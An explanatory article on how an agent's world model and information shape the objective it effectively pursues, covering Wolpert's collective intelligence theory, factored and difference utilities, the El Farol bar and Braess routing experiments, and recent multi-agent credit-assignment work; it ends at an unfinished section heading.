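# How an agent's model of the world shapes the utility function it pursues

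## The agent, its model of the world and its utility function

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions. A thermostat barely meets this definition, while a chess program or a delivery drone meets it more fully. The designer of an artificial agent has some purpose in mind for it, and the standard way to specify that purpose is with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent then acts to make this number high. Because it cannot observe the number directly, it has to rely on its observations, a model of how the world behaves, and whatever it knows about the utility function itself. Two agents with the same utility function but different information can therefore behave as if they had different goals.

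Here, words like "belief" and "goal" name parts of a mathematical description and do not imply that the agent has an inner life. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, bases the utility an agent is "trying" to maximise only on the agent's behaviour and assumes nothing about the mechanism that produces it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals, but argues that describing AI agents as having goals has become a useful way to predict what they will do.

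### States, observations, beliefs and policies

One example of an agent is a machine that looks after a box of vaccines. At any moment, the vaccines are in one of two *states*, cold or warm. The machine cannot observe the state directly. It receives an *observation*, a thermometer reading, which depends on the state but can be wrong. It then chooses an *action*, either running a cooler or leaving it idle. The next state depends on the old state, the action and chance. Researchers call this kind of setting a partially observable Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on the agent's observations and actions so far.

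An agent's *world model* is its account of which states the world can be in, how they change under the agent's actions, and what the agent would observe in each. Levine writes it as a pair (p, T), where p gives the probabilities linking states to observations and T gives the probability of each next state after each action. Others use the term more loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, and proposes to define it as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. A model's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and features it uses to describe the world. The vaccine machine's ontology contains only two states, cold and warm.

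A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, given the history so far. To update it, the agent first applies T to the old belief, adding up for each new state the probability of arriving there from each old one. It then applies Bayes's rule, multiplying each state's probability by the chance that this state would have produced the reading just received, and rescaling so that the total is one.

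Suppose the machine starts with a 0.5 probability that the vaccines are cold. In its model, the thermometer reads "cold" 90% of the time when the vaccines are cold and 20% of the time when they are warm. If nothing changes in the box, one "cold" reading raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and a second raises it to about 0.95. If the thermometer is stuck, its readings carry no information about the vaccines, but the machine still updates its belief in the same way because its model doesn't include the possibility of a stuck thermometer.

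### Choosing by the agent's own model

Given a policy π, the world model assigns a probability Q(τ | π) to every trajectory τ, which is a complete sequence of states, observations and actions. The policy's expected utility is the sum of Q(τ | π) × u(τ) over all trajectories, where u is the utility function. An ideal agent picks the policy that maximizes this sum. The world's true dynamics are not part of this calculation and only affect what happens after the agent has chosen.

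Suppose the vaccine machine gains 10 units of utility if the vaccines stay cold and loses 1 if it runs the cooler. If it believes that running the cooler raises the chance of the vaccines staying cold from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 with the cooler on and 0.5 × 10 = 5 with it off, so the machine runs it. If it believes that the chance rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, the expected utility is 8.7 with the cooler on and 9.5 with it off, so the machine leaves it off.

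| Believed chance of cold when idle | Believed chance of cold with cooler | Score for idling | Score for running | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 5 | 8 | Run |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 9.5 | 8.7 | Idle |

The utility function is the same in both rows, but the agent acts differently. It runs the cooler if it believes that doing so raises the chance of cold by more than 0.1, because a tenth of the utility of cold equals the utility lost by running the cooler.

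Wrongly believing the second row is worse than wrongly believing the first. If the first row is true and the machine believes the second, it idles and expects 9.5, but gets 5 on average when it could have had 8. If the second row is true and it believes the first, it wastes some electricity and gets 8.7 instead of 9.5.

In both cases, the agent's policy is the best available by its own calculations, so the mistake can't be detected from them. Judging the agent requires other probabilities. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the designer's probabilities. They argue that a prior (the starting probabilities) that the designer has installed in an agent is part of the agent, so it should be evaluated with the rest of it and cannot also be the standard for the evaluation.

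The mathematics does not require the probabilities to be the agent's actual degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists two alternatives, objective chances and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. But an agent can only calculate with the probabilities it has, so its actual degrees of belief are the ones that predict its acts. The version of the theory that uses them is called subjective expected utility. In its best-known form, by the statistician Leonard Savage, states are features of the world outside the agent's control, outcomes are what the agent cares about, and an act is a function from states to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this keeps belief and desire separate, because beliefs concern states and desires concern outcomes. To keep them separate,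 Savage has to assume that an outcome is equally desirable whatever state it occurs in.

The scheme is at best an idealisation of actual AI systems, since exact Bayesian updating and a search through every policy would need far more computing power than any real agent has. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested a weaker requirement, that the probability a model reports is the belief behind its decision. They gave language models stylised medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability that the patient had a condition and for a decision. If the requirement held, the decision would carry no information about the diagnosis beyond the reported probability. The decisions did carry extra information, so the reports left out some of what the models had used, although the gap was small for the strongest models. In the theory,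 "belief" therefore has to mean whatever probability governs the choice, and a model's own statement is decent but imperfect evidence of it.

### What the numbers in a utility function mean

An agent's preferences fix its utility function only up to scale and zero point, because replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves every choice unchanged. The 10 and the 1 in the vaccine example are therefore not amounts of anything. If every utility is multiplied by 4 and increased by 1, running scores 33 and idling 21 under the first set of beliefs, while running scores 35.8 and idling 39 under the second. The machine still runs in the first case and idles in the second.

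The classical justification for expected utility maximisation is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that if it prefers A to B and B to C it also prefers A to C, that sufficiently small changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. An agent that meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its scale and zero point.

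An agent's choices under uncertainty depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between its utilities as well as on how it ranks outcomes, because the gaps determine how much risk of a bad outcome it will accept for a chance of a good one. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and a walker assigns a utility of 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it.

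A score of 8 therefore means nothing on its own, and a designer's 8 is not the same quantity as an agent's 8. An agent's utility function agrees with its designer's when both rank the same uncertain prospects in the same order.

### Intended utility, private utility and effective objective

"The agent's goal" can refer to three different functions. The *intended utility* is the ranking of outcomes that the designer wants served. The *private utility*, Wolpert's term, is the function an individual agent is set up to maximise. The *effective objective* is the function that best describes what the agent's choices actually promote, given the information it has.

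For the vaccine machine, the intended utility might concern whether the vaccines still work when they reach a patient. The private utility is the formula with the 10 and the 1. To find the effective objective, one has to watch what the machine does in the real world. Suppose the cooler raises the chance that the vaccines stay cold from 0.5 to 0.9, but the machine believes it raises the chance only from 0.95 to 0.97, and so leaves it off. A well-informed machine would do the same only if it valued cold vaccines at less than 2.5 times the cost of cooling. The machine's behavior therefore gives saving electricity more weight, relative to cold vaccines, than its utility function does. An observer who saw only that the cooler was off could not tell whether the machine was misinformed or placed a low value on cold vaccines.

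The intended utility may not be written down anywhere. Marklund and colleagues use the term "specification uncertainty" for when a designer has not yet worked out which formula expresses their own preferences. They assume the designer could write the formula given enough time, as one might write a program. That assumption is optimistic about people, but even if it holds, the designer usually has to hand over an agent before the formula is finished.

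### How information shapes the effective objective

An agent's world model is only part of its *worldview*, Wolpert's term for all the information the agent uses to choose its move. The worldview also includes the agent's data, its prior biases, any commands it receives and anything it knows about its own utility. The vaccine machine's worldview includes its thermometer log, its model of coolers and whatever it has learned about how its score works. This information affects what the machine ends up promoting in three ways, and each allows a different failure.

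An agent's worldview sets the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, so an agent with the right goal can still do the wrong thing. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone with a friendly purpose and a faulty map. If the map marks a highway as the destination, the drone puts the pizza down in traffic. More experience often corrects such errors, but not always, because an agent's actions determine which data it gets. Suppose the vaccine machine correctly believes that a box has a 0.5 chance of being cold if the machine idles, but wrongly believes that running the cooler raises this only to 0.55. Running then scores 4.5 and idling scores 5, so the machine idles. Half its boxes are warm, as it predicted, and it never collects the data that would correct its estimate for the cooler.

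Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use mathematics from economics to build a general account on this loop. Their agent can represent only a fixed class of models. It settles on the models that best fit its own experience, weighting each action's prediction errors by how often it takes that action, and then picks the best action according to those models. Errors about actions it never takes have no weight. Xu and colleagues call the class misspecified if, for some action, even the best model in it stays a positive distance from the true probabilities. The vaccine machine can get stuck without a misspecified class if it never tries the cooler. With a misspecified class, even trying every action may not be enough, because no model in the class matches the true probabilities.

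*An agent can assign utility only to states that its model of the world contains.* Freezing ruins some vaccines, but a machine whose model has only the states "cold" and "warm" classifies a frozen box as "cold" and gives it the full 10. Even if the machine knew the exact probability of "cold", it would have no way to prefer a chilled box to a frozen one. Any agent with finite resources has to merge some states in this way. The Shanghai team wants a world model to keep causal and physical structure and discard nuisances such as changes of lighting and texture. But which details are nuisances depends on what someone values, and a model trained for prediction may drop a distinction the designer cares about. Adding detail to a model also causes a problem. If engineers replace the two-state model with one that tracks temperature in degrees, the old utility function no longer has the states it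 assigned numbers to, and someone or something has to decide which temperatures now get the 10.

*An agent's model of the world may or may not include the formula for its utility.* Wolpert allows for agents that try to maximise a private utility without knowing its functional form, the rule relating the utility to the state of the world. Such an agent has only the scores its past moves earned, and it can generalise wrongly from them. Levine similarly points out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards, often does not adopt the reward function as its own effective utility, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

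The vaccine machine can go wrong this way even if its probabilities are accurate. Suppose it has run the cooler every day and received a score each evening, always 9 when the vaccines were cold and −1 when they were warm. Those scores fit the true formula, which gives 10 points for cold vaccines and subtracts 1 for running the cooler. They also fit a formula that gives 9 for cold and −1 for warm and subtracts nothing for the cooler. In a cool climate, the chance that the vaccines stay cold might be 0.95 with the cooler off and 0.97 with it on. Under the true formula, the machine should leave the cooler off, for an expected score of 9.5 rather than 8.7. If it uses the other formula, it keeps the cooler on, because it expects 8.7 with the cooler on and 8.5 with it off. The scores from further days of running the cooler will still fit both formulas.

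## The designer's utility and the agent's private utility

The vaccine machine is a single agent, and its designer cares only about what that agent achieves. A data network contains hundreds of routers that each choose where to send packets, and its designer cares about how much traffic the whole network delivers. Wolpert calls this kind of system a *collective*. Its *world utility*, written G, assigns a value to every possible history of the whole system and serves as the intended utility. Each agent also has a private utility. The designer chooses only the set-up, s, not the agents' moves. The set-up includes the private utilities and can also include the number of agents, what each one controls and how they learn.

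A human economy is also a collective. Wolpert (2003), in *Collective Intelligence*, treats people's personal rewards as their private utilities and suggests gross domestic product, averaged over time, as a possible G. People who pursue their own rewards can lower G, as when everyone overuses a shared resource, and antitrust law is meant to prevent one version of this by changing incentives. Regulators have to work around the desires people already have, but a designer of artificial agents can write every private utility from scratch, as Wolpert and Tumer (1999) point out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. The obvious choice, G itself, often works badly in large systems.

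### The central equation

To explain why, Wolpert starts with a measure of how well each agent did. An agent's *context* is everything that affects the outcome but isn't determined by the agent's own move. In the simplest version, its *intelligence* with respect to some utility is the fraction of its possible moves that would have scored no higher than the move it made, in the same context. An intelligence of 1 means that no other move would have scored higher. The measure doesn't depend on how the agent chose, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful calculation that leads to the same move.

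Each agent has one intelligence with respect to its private utility and another with respect to G. Let p be the list of all the agents' private intelligences, and w the list of their intelligences with respect to G. The central equation is

P(G | s) = Σ P(G | w, s) × P(w | p, s) × P(p | s),

where the sum runs over all possible values of w and p (an integral, if they vary continuously). It follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any collective. Its value is that each factor is a separate problem for the designer.

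P(p | s) describes how well the agents do by their own private utilities. To do well, they must work out which moves raise those utilities, which is a problem for machine learning. P(w | p, s) describes whether agents that do well by their private utilities also do well by G, which is closer to the concerns of economics. P(G | w, s) describes whether G is high when each agent's move is good by G, given the others' moves. G can still be low because the system may be stuck at a local maximum, and methods for escaping local maxima come from the study of search. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, report that combining such methods with well-chosen private utilities beat simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, by more than two orders of magnitude.

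### Factored utilities

A private utility g is *factored* with respect to G if, in any fixed context, a change of the agent's move raises g exactly when it raises G. In symbols, for any two outcomes z and z′ with the same context,

sgn[g(z) − g(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)],

where sgn is +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether its argument is positive, zero or negative. Each agent's two intelligences are then equal, so P(w | p, s) is as good as alignment alone can make it.

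Wolpert proves that g is factored if and only if, within each context r, it equals Φ_r(G) for some strictly increasing function Φ_r. If g is factored, two moves that lead to the same G in context r must also lead to the same g, so the move affects g only through G. A move that leads to a higher G must also lead to a higher g, so Φ_r is strictly increasing. Conversely, if Φ_r is strictly increasing, g ranks moves in the same order as G, so g is factored.

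Φ_r can differ from one context to the next. An agent could receive G in one context and G − 1,000 in another, and its utility would still be factored, because its move can't change the context. But factoredness only guarantees that the private utility and G agree about moves within a known context, so an agent that doesn't know its context may reject a move that raises the expected value of G. Suppose the agent receives G in one context and 3G in another, and the two are equally likely. A move that raises G by 10 in the first context and lowers it by 6 in the second raises the expected value of G by 2. It changes the expected private utility by (10 − 18)/2 = −4, so an agent that maximises expected utility rejects it.

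A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can raise its private utility by changing only its own move. In a factored system, these are exactly the outcomes in which no agent can raise G by changing only its own move, but they don't necessarily maximize G. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and G is 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left and 0 if they differ. Both choosing left is an equilibrium under any factored private utilities, because either agent would lower G from 1 to 0 by switching alone, even though switching together would raise it to 2.

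The agents may also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies congestion games, in which players share resources that become slower with use. It proves that standard learning rules can become chaotic in these games if the agents respond strongly to the delays they experience. This can happen even with a very large population, where conditions are especially favourable because the equilibrium minimises a single function shared by all the players. The usual proofs of convergence avoid the problem by assuming that the agents adjust very slowly.

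### Why giving every agent G can fail

G is factored with respect to itself. Researchers call a collective in which every agent receives G a *team game*, but this arrangement limits what the agents can learn.

Suppose 101 agents each choose 0 or 1, and G is the sum of their moves, so every agent should choose 1. One agent tries each move n times while the other 100 choose at random, then compares the average G for the two moves. The sum of the others' moves has a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼) = 5, while the agent's own move changes G by only 1. The difference between the two averages therefore has a standard error of 5√(2/n), and the true difference of 1 equals two standard errors when n = 200. With only 10 trials of each move, the standard error is about 2.2, and the agent ranks the moves wrongly about a third of the time.

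Each move must be tried twice as many times as there are other agents, so with 1,001 agents each move needs 2,000 trials. What real agents are trying to learn also changes, because the other agents are learning at the same time.

Wolpert calls the relevant property *learnability*, the gap between the expected utilities of two moves divided by the typical spread of the utility when the move stays the same. The full theory uses a broader quantity, *ambiguity*, which compares entire distributions. For an agent that receives G in this example, learnability is 1/5. A better learning algorithm helps only partly, since even an ideal Bayesian learner can choose badly if its data are mostly noise. Tumer and Wolpert compare the problem to paying employees in stock options. Options align each employee's pay with the company's value but usually work better in small companies, because employees in a large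 one can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

If the designer subtracts the other agents' moves from G, only the agent's own move, 0 or 1, remains, so the agent needs to try each move only once.

### Difference utilities

This subtraction works for any G. Write x for the agent's move and r for its context. A *difference utility* has the form

g(x, r) = G(x, r) − D(r),

where D can be any function that doesn't depend on x. Within a context, D is a constant, so g is a strictly increasing function of G and is therefore factored. Wolpert also allows a positive multiplier that varies with the context. Without one, the trouble with unknown contexts disappears: the expected value of g is the expected value of G minus a quantity that is the same for every move, so the agent ranks its moves as G would even if it is uncertain.

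A game with these utilities is strategically equivalent to the team game, in Piliouras and colleagues' terms, and has the same equilibria. An agent that could see what each of its moves would have earned in the current context would gain nothing from the subtraction, since D changes all the scores by the same amount. The subtraction helps agents that have to estimate scores from experience, where they try different moves in different contexts.

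The same reasoning covers policy-gradient learning, a common way to train neural networks by reinforcement. The learner tries a move x, which its policy π chooses with probability π(x), then adjusts its parameters in the direction ∇log π(x), multiplied by the reward. Subtracting b from the reward changes the average adjustment by −b Σ π(x)∇log π(x) = −b∇Σ π(x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, prove a version of this result for teams of language models. They also show that subtracting b reduces the variance of the adjustments if b is close enough to an ideal value, but isn't guaranteed to. A badly chosen D can add noise. If the designer of the 101-agent system mistakenly added the others' moves to G instead of subtracting them, the utility would still be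 factored, but the standard deviation would be 10 and each agent would need 800 trials of each move.

The *wonderful life utility* is a difference utility with a simple recipe for D:

WLU(x, r) = G(x, r) − G(c, r),

where c is a fixed move, called the clamped move. If c means doing nothing, the utility is the agent's marginal contribution to G. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. A designer who has the formula for G and a record of what happened can compute this utility without a model of the system's dynamics. They replace the agent's part of the record with c and evaluate G again, even if the resulting history could never occur. For the result to be factored, however, they have to clamp everything that the agent's move influences, which may include later events and the moves of other agents.

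The *aristocrat utility* uses the D that makes learnability as high as possible. Subtracting D(r) leaves the expected gap between two moves unchanged, so the best D is the one that minimises the remaining spread, averaged over the agent's moves. As with any sum of squared deviations, the minimum is at the mean:

AU(x, r) = G(x, r) − Σ f(x′) G(x′, r),

where f gives the weight of each possible move x′. The agent's utility is how much better its actual move was than its average move in the same context. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives this comparison with the average as the loose inspiration for the name.

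An agent with two moves, 0 and 1, needs half as many trials with the aristocrat utility as with the wonderful life utility to estimate the gap between the moves equally precisely. Let Δ(r) be how much G rises in context r when the agent switches from 0 to 1. The wonderful life utility with 0 as the clamped move is 0 for move 0 and Δ for move 1. The aristocrat utility with equal weights is −Δ/2 for move 0 and +Δ/2 for move 1. The gap is Δ in both cases, but if Δ has variance v, the estimated gap after n trials of each move has variance v/n with the wonderful life utility and v/(2n) with the aristocrat utility.

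This requires evaluating G for every move the agent could have made. Tumer and Wolpert suggest clamping to the agent's average move as an approximation that takes less computation. With three equally likely actions, the clamped move would be a third of each, which no agent could perform. They report that clamping to the average move almost always gives far better values of G than clamping to doing nothing.

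Wolpert warns that these utilities can do worse than a team game if the conditions of the theory are badly violated, and that performance can suffer substantially if the designer doesn't also rescale the utility to suit the learning algorithm. A utility also generally can't be both factored and completely free of other agents' influence. Suppose G = xy, where x is one agent's move and y is another's, and each can be positive or negative. Increasing x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so no utility that depends on x alone can be factored.

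### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide when to visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. In their version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with y visitors adds αy·e^(−y/6) to G, and this amount is largest when y is 6. In one set of runs only one night counted, with α = 7, and in the other all seven counted equally, with α = 1.

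The seven nights can comfortably hold only a quarter of the agents. When all nights count, the best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This gives a weekly G of about 13.2, compared with 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly.

Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for every night and, after a visit, moved that night's estimate towards the reward it had received. It chose a night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates more strongly as time went on. Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards using the same learning settings and averaged the results over 50 runs.

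| Reward to each agent | One night counts | All nights count |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its own night's contribution | Poor, and worsens with time | Poor, and worsens with time |
| G for the week | Best G after 1,250 weeks | Best G after 6,500 weeks |
| Wonderful life: G minus G if it had stayed at home | Best G about 5 times sooner | Best G more than 30 times sooner |

The equal shares are not factored, even though they add up to G. Suppose only one night counts and it already has 6 visitors. A seventh lowers G from 15.45 to 15.26, but still attends because its share is 2.18 and it would get nothing on any other night. Each further agent has the same incentive, and if all 168 attend, G is practically zero. With the wonderful life reward, the seventh visitor would get −0.19, so it does better on another night.

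The wonderful life reward also requires less information than G. An agent can compute it from the attendance on its own night alone, whereas G requires the attendance on all seven nights. G also performed well with few agents, as the theory predicts, but fell behind as the number of agents grew. The exact speed-ups would probably change with a better learner or separate settings for each reward.

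### When the designer misjudges an agent's influence

The wonderful life reward worked in the bar problem because an agent's choice had little effect on what the others did later. Wolpert and Tumer then built a case in which this was not true. Some agents were leaders, and each leader had two followers that always attended the same night as the leader, regardless of their own choices.

Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1. A leader and its two followers contribute 1 to G if they all attend night 1, and nothing if they all attend night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. If the designer clamps the leader and both followers to night 0, the leader's reward for choosing night 1 is 1 − 0 = 1. If the designer overlooks the followers and clamps only the leader, the subtracted term is the value of an outcome in which the leader attends night 0 and the followers attend night 1. This outcome can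 never happen, but the formula for G still gives it a value. If that value is 3, the leader's reward is 1 − 3 = −2 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it learns to choose night 0 and G falls.

In experiments with values chosen to produce this effect, G fell towards its worst possible level when the designer left every leader's followers out of the calculation. It also fell when the designer guessed at random which agents each leader influenced. Wolpert and Tumer then added a procedure that used past attendance to find the two agents whose choices correlated most strongly with each agent's, and clamped those as well. When they switched it on after 500 weeks, G quickly rose to its maximum. The leaders' learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the fault lay in the designer's model of who influences whom, which entered the private utility through the subtracted term.

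### Routing traffic

Routers usually send each packet along what appears to be the shortest path. This can produce Braess's paradox, in which adding a link to a network makes traffic slower. In a standard example, six units of traffic travel from A to B, either through C or through D. When a link carries x units, the delay for each unit is 10x on A–C and D–B, and 50 + x on C–B and A–D. With three units on each route, each unit's delay is 30 + 53 = 83, for a total of 498.

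Suppose engineers add a link from C to D with a cost of 10 + x. A unit that switches from the route through C to the path A–C–D–B has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. This saves the unit 2 but raises the total cost for all traffic to 524. Once traffic settles with two units on each of the three routes, each unit's cost is 92. A shortest-path router switches because of the saving of 2. If G is the negative of total cost, a router using a wonderful life utility would count the increase of 26 and reject the new path.

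In simulations, Wolpert and Tumer gave each router a wonderful life utility based on a guess about which parts of the network it affected. They compared these learning routers, which had imperfect knowledge of the traffic, with an idealised shortest-path system in which every router always knew the true shortest paths. According to *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, average costs were up to 32% higher under the idealised system, which suffered from Braess's paradox where the learning routers avoided it. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives the slightly weaker result that the learning routers "almost always" avoided the paradox. The comparison shows that better information about the world doesn't make up for a private utility that leaves out the agent's effects on others. The simulated networks were small, and the learning routers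 assumed that current traffic would not affect later loads, so the comparison doesn't show how such routers would do on a full-sized network.

### Difference rewards in recent multi-agent learning

Machine-learning researchers now call the problem *credit assignment* and usually call the difference utility a *difference reward*. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) observes that most methods instead keep a shared team reward and estimate each agent's contribution inside the learning algorithm.

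The problem has become more pressing with teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites a system whose runs reach 1,500 coordinated steps, so a single reward at the end gives very little information about any one step. Li and colleagues tried a difference reward on a much smaller team. One model, the Thinker, wrote reasoning, and another, the Solver, used it to answer a mathematics question. The Thinker's credit was the team's score minus the score the Solver got by answering alone. The Solver had no matching difference reward, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

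With one training algorithm, the method beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 of the test's 500 problems. Results on other tests were mixed. On the AMC23 competition problems, one model's score rose from 42.5% to 52.5% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computation, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

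Other researchers use Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal contribution over the different groups of teammates it might have joined. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses them to separate the contributions of planning and working agents, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that an agent that duplicates another's work receives almost no reward. But a Shapley reward is not always factored. Suppose an agent with one partner can choose between two methods. The first scores 10 with the partner and 0 alone, and the second scores 9 either way. The partner scores 0 alone. The agent's Shapley value is the average of its contribution alone and its contribution to the pair, which is 5 for the first method and 9 for the second. The agent therefore prefers the second method, although the first is better for the team. With a difference reward, it would receive 10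 for the first and 9 for the second, so it would prefer the first.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares difference rewards with a shared reward. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a simulated fire on a 64 × 64 grid. The simulator can save any moment and replay it with the same random events. To compute an agent's difference reward, Moghaddasi replays one step without that agent's firefighting and measures how much more of the map burns. Using the same learning algorithm, the average burn score, which measures how long the map's cells burned, was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs. They also did better in all eight comparisons with a simpler individual reward for treating cells on or next to the fire,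 so individual feedback alone doesn't explain the gain.

Difference rewards work less well when a task needs several agents at once. If moving an object takes three agents and only two turn up, removing either one doesn't change the team's score, so both receive zero. The reward is still factored, but it gives them no incentive to be there. Moghaddasi describes an earlier method, D++, that deals with this by adding imaginary copies of an agent and measuring how the team's score would change.

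Replay also requires a simulator that can return to any moment, which most real settings lack. The usual substitute is a *critic*, a neural network that learns to predict the team's return from the agents' actions. Moghaddasi tested critics modelled on COMA, which credits an agent with the predicted return of its action minus the average prediction over all its possible actions. This is the aristocrat utility with learned predictions in place of G. Training with these critics worked no better than training on the shared reward. The critics explained about 90% of the variance in the team's return, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. Random events affect the return far more than any one action does, so a critic can predict the return accurately and still be badly wrong about the small differences between actions. A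 critic is also trained only on the results of actions that agents took, which don't determine what other actions would have earned.

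## Agents that do not know the formula of their own utility

The agents in the bar problem learned from their rewards without knowing the formula that determined them. Wolpert's theory allows for this, since a worldview "may or may not provide the agent with the functional form" of its private utility. The designer knows the formula, having chosen it, but the agent may have to act on a guess about what it is.

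Suppose an agent has three possible moves, and its private utility follows one of two formulas. The agent considers them equally likely.

| Move | Score under formula 1 | Score under formula 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent picks C, which is best under neither formula. If it knew the formula, it would pick A or B and score 10, which is 4 points more than C scores under either formula. The agent has calculated correctly, because C has the highest expected score as long as the probability of formula 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. But an observer who assumed that the agent knew its own utility formula would infer a third formula that ranks C first.

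### What counts as a worldview

Wolpert sets three formal conditions on a worldview, written n. The first is that any change in n must change the probability of at least one move. If the vaccine machine stores the date but the date never affects whether it runs the cooler, the date is not part of its worldview.

The second is that n must include everything that influences the choice. In symbols, P(x | n, W) = P(x | n), where x is the move and W is any other variable in the analysis. For example, the true temperature of the vaccines can affect the machine's choice only through something in n, such as the thermometer reading.

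Many variables can meet both conditions, including the move itself. The move qualifies because changing it changes its own probability, and once it is given, nothing else matters. The third condition excludes this trivial answer by requiring the worldview to be a variable whose information gives an ideal Bayesian guesser the best expected performance among those that meet the first two conditions.

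A formula stored in a file that the agent never uses is therefore outside its worldview. The definition also treats ignorance of the formula like ignorance of the world, representing both in a single distribution, P(r, s | n), where r is the agent's context and s is the designer's set-up, including the private utility.

### Ambiguity and the first premise

A designer usually can't predict exactly how a learning algorithm will turn a worldview into a move. Wolpert therefore looks for a property of worldviews that should lead to better choices with almost any reasonable algorithm.

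For each move, the worldview implies a distribution of likely scores. Suppose we draw a score independently for each of two moves and subtract the score of the worse move from the score of the one that is actually better. *Ambiguity* is the cumulative distribution of this difference, so its value at y is the probability that the difference is at most y. Low ambiguity means that, under the worldview, the better move is likely to score much higher than the worse one.

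Suppose formula 1 is true, so A is better than C. When the formulas are equally likely, A's score minus C's is either 4 or −6, with probability 0.5 each. If new data raise the probability of formula 1 to 0.9, the difference is 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1. The ambiguity between −6 and 4 falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and doesn't rise anywhere. It also falls for the other two pairs of moves. The agent now expects 9 from A, 6 from C and 1 from B, so it picks A.

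The *first premise* generalises this. If one worldview has lower ambiguity than another for every pair of moves, the agent will tend to choose better moves with the less ambiguous one. More precisely, the chance that the agent's move falls below any given level of quality is never higher and is sometimes lower.

This is an assumption about learning algorithms, and no such rule can hold for all of them. For example, an algorithm that always picked the move with the lowest expected score would do worse as its worldview improved. Wolpert argues that the assumption is as conservative as possible, because it applies only when the whole distribution shifts in the right direction.

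The premise is also cautious, so it often gives no answer. If the designer doubles every score, the possible differences between A and C change from 4 and −6 to 8 and −12. This lowers the ambiguity between 4 and 8 but raises it between −12 and −6, so the premise doesn't favour either scale.

Drawing the two scores independently also loses information. A and B can't both score 10, since that would require both formulas to be true, but independent draws give both a 10 a quarter of the time. Wolpert considers drawing both scores from the same situation instead. He keeps the independent version because an agent's records usually contain only one move per situation, so they rarely show what two moves would have scored in the same situation.

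### The second premise: treating the agent as if it knew

To compare two private utilities, a designer has to predict how the agent would behave with each. Strictly, the prediction should use the probabilities that the agent's worldview gives to the possible utilities. The *second premise* lets the designer instead predict as if the agent knew its actual utility, when averaging over the worldviews that the set-up is likely to produce.

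The premise holds exactly if the worldview specifies the private utility and affects the agent's moves only through the ambiguities. It can hold approximately for an agent that has never seen the formula, as long as its data contain enough information about the set-up that produced them. In the bar problem, for example, an agent rewarded with G would soon have very different data from one rewarded with the wonderful life utility.

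The second premise fails if the agent's worldview is the same whatever its utility. Suppose the agent choosing among A, B and C receives no data. It picks C under both formulas and scores 6. A designer relying on the premise would expect it to pick A under formula 1 and B under formula 2, scoring 10 each time.

The alternative is to specify a prior over the possible utilities. A prior of 0.5 on each formula correctly predicts C. Wolpert calls this approach "a fraught exercise", because the designer has to assign a probability to every possible set-up and average over them. The second premise avoids the problem by putting all the probability on the actual set-up. A weaker assumption would suffice for his results, but he uses the stronger one for clarity. Either way, the designer needs some reason to think that the agent's data will reflect its utility.

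### The third premise: how a utility shapes the data

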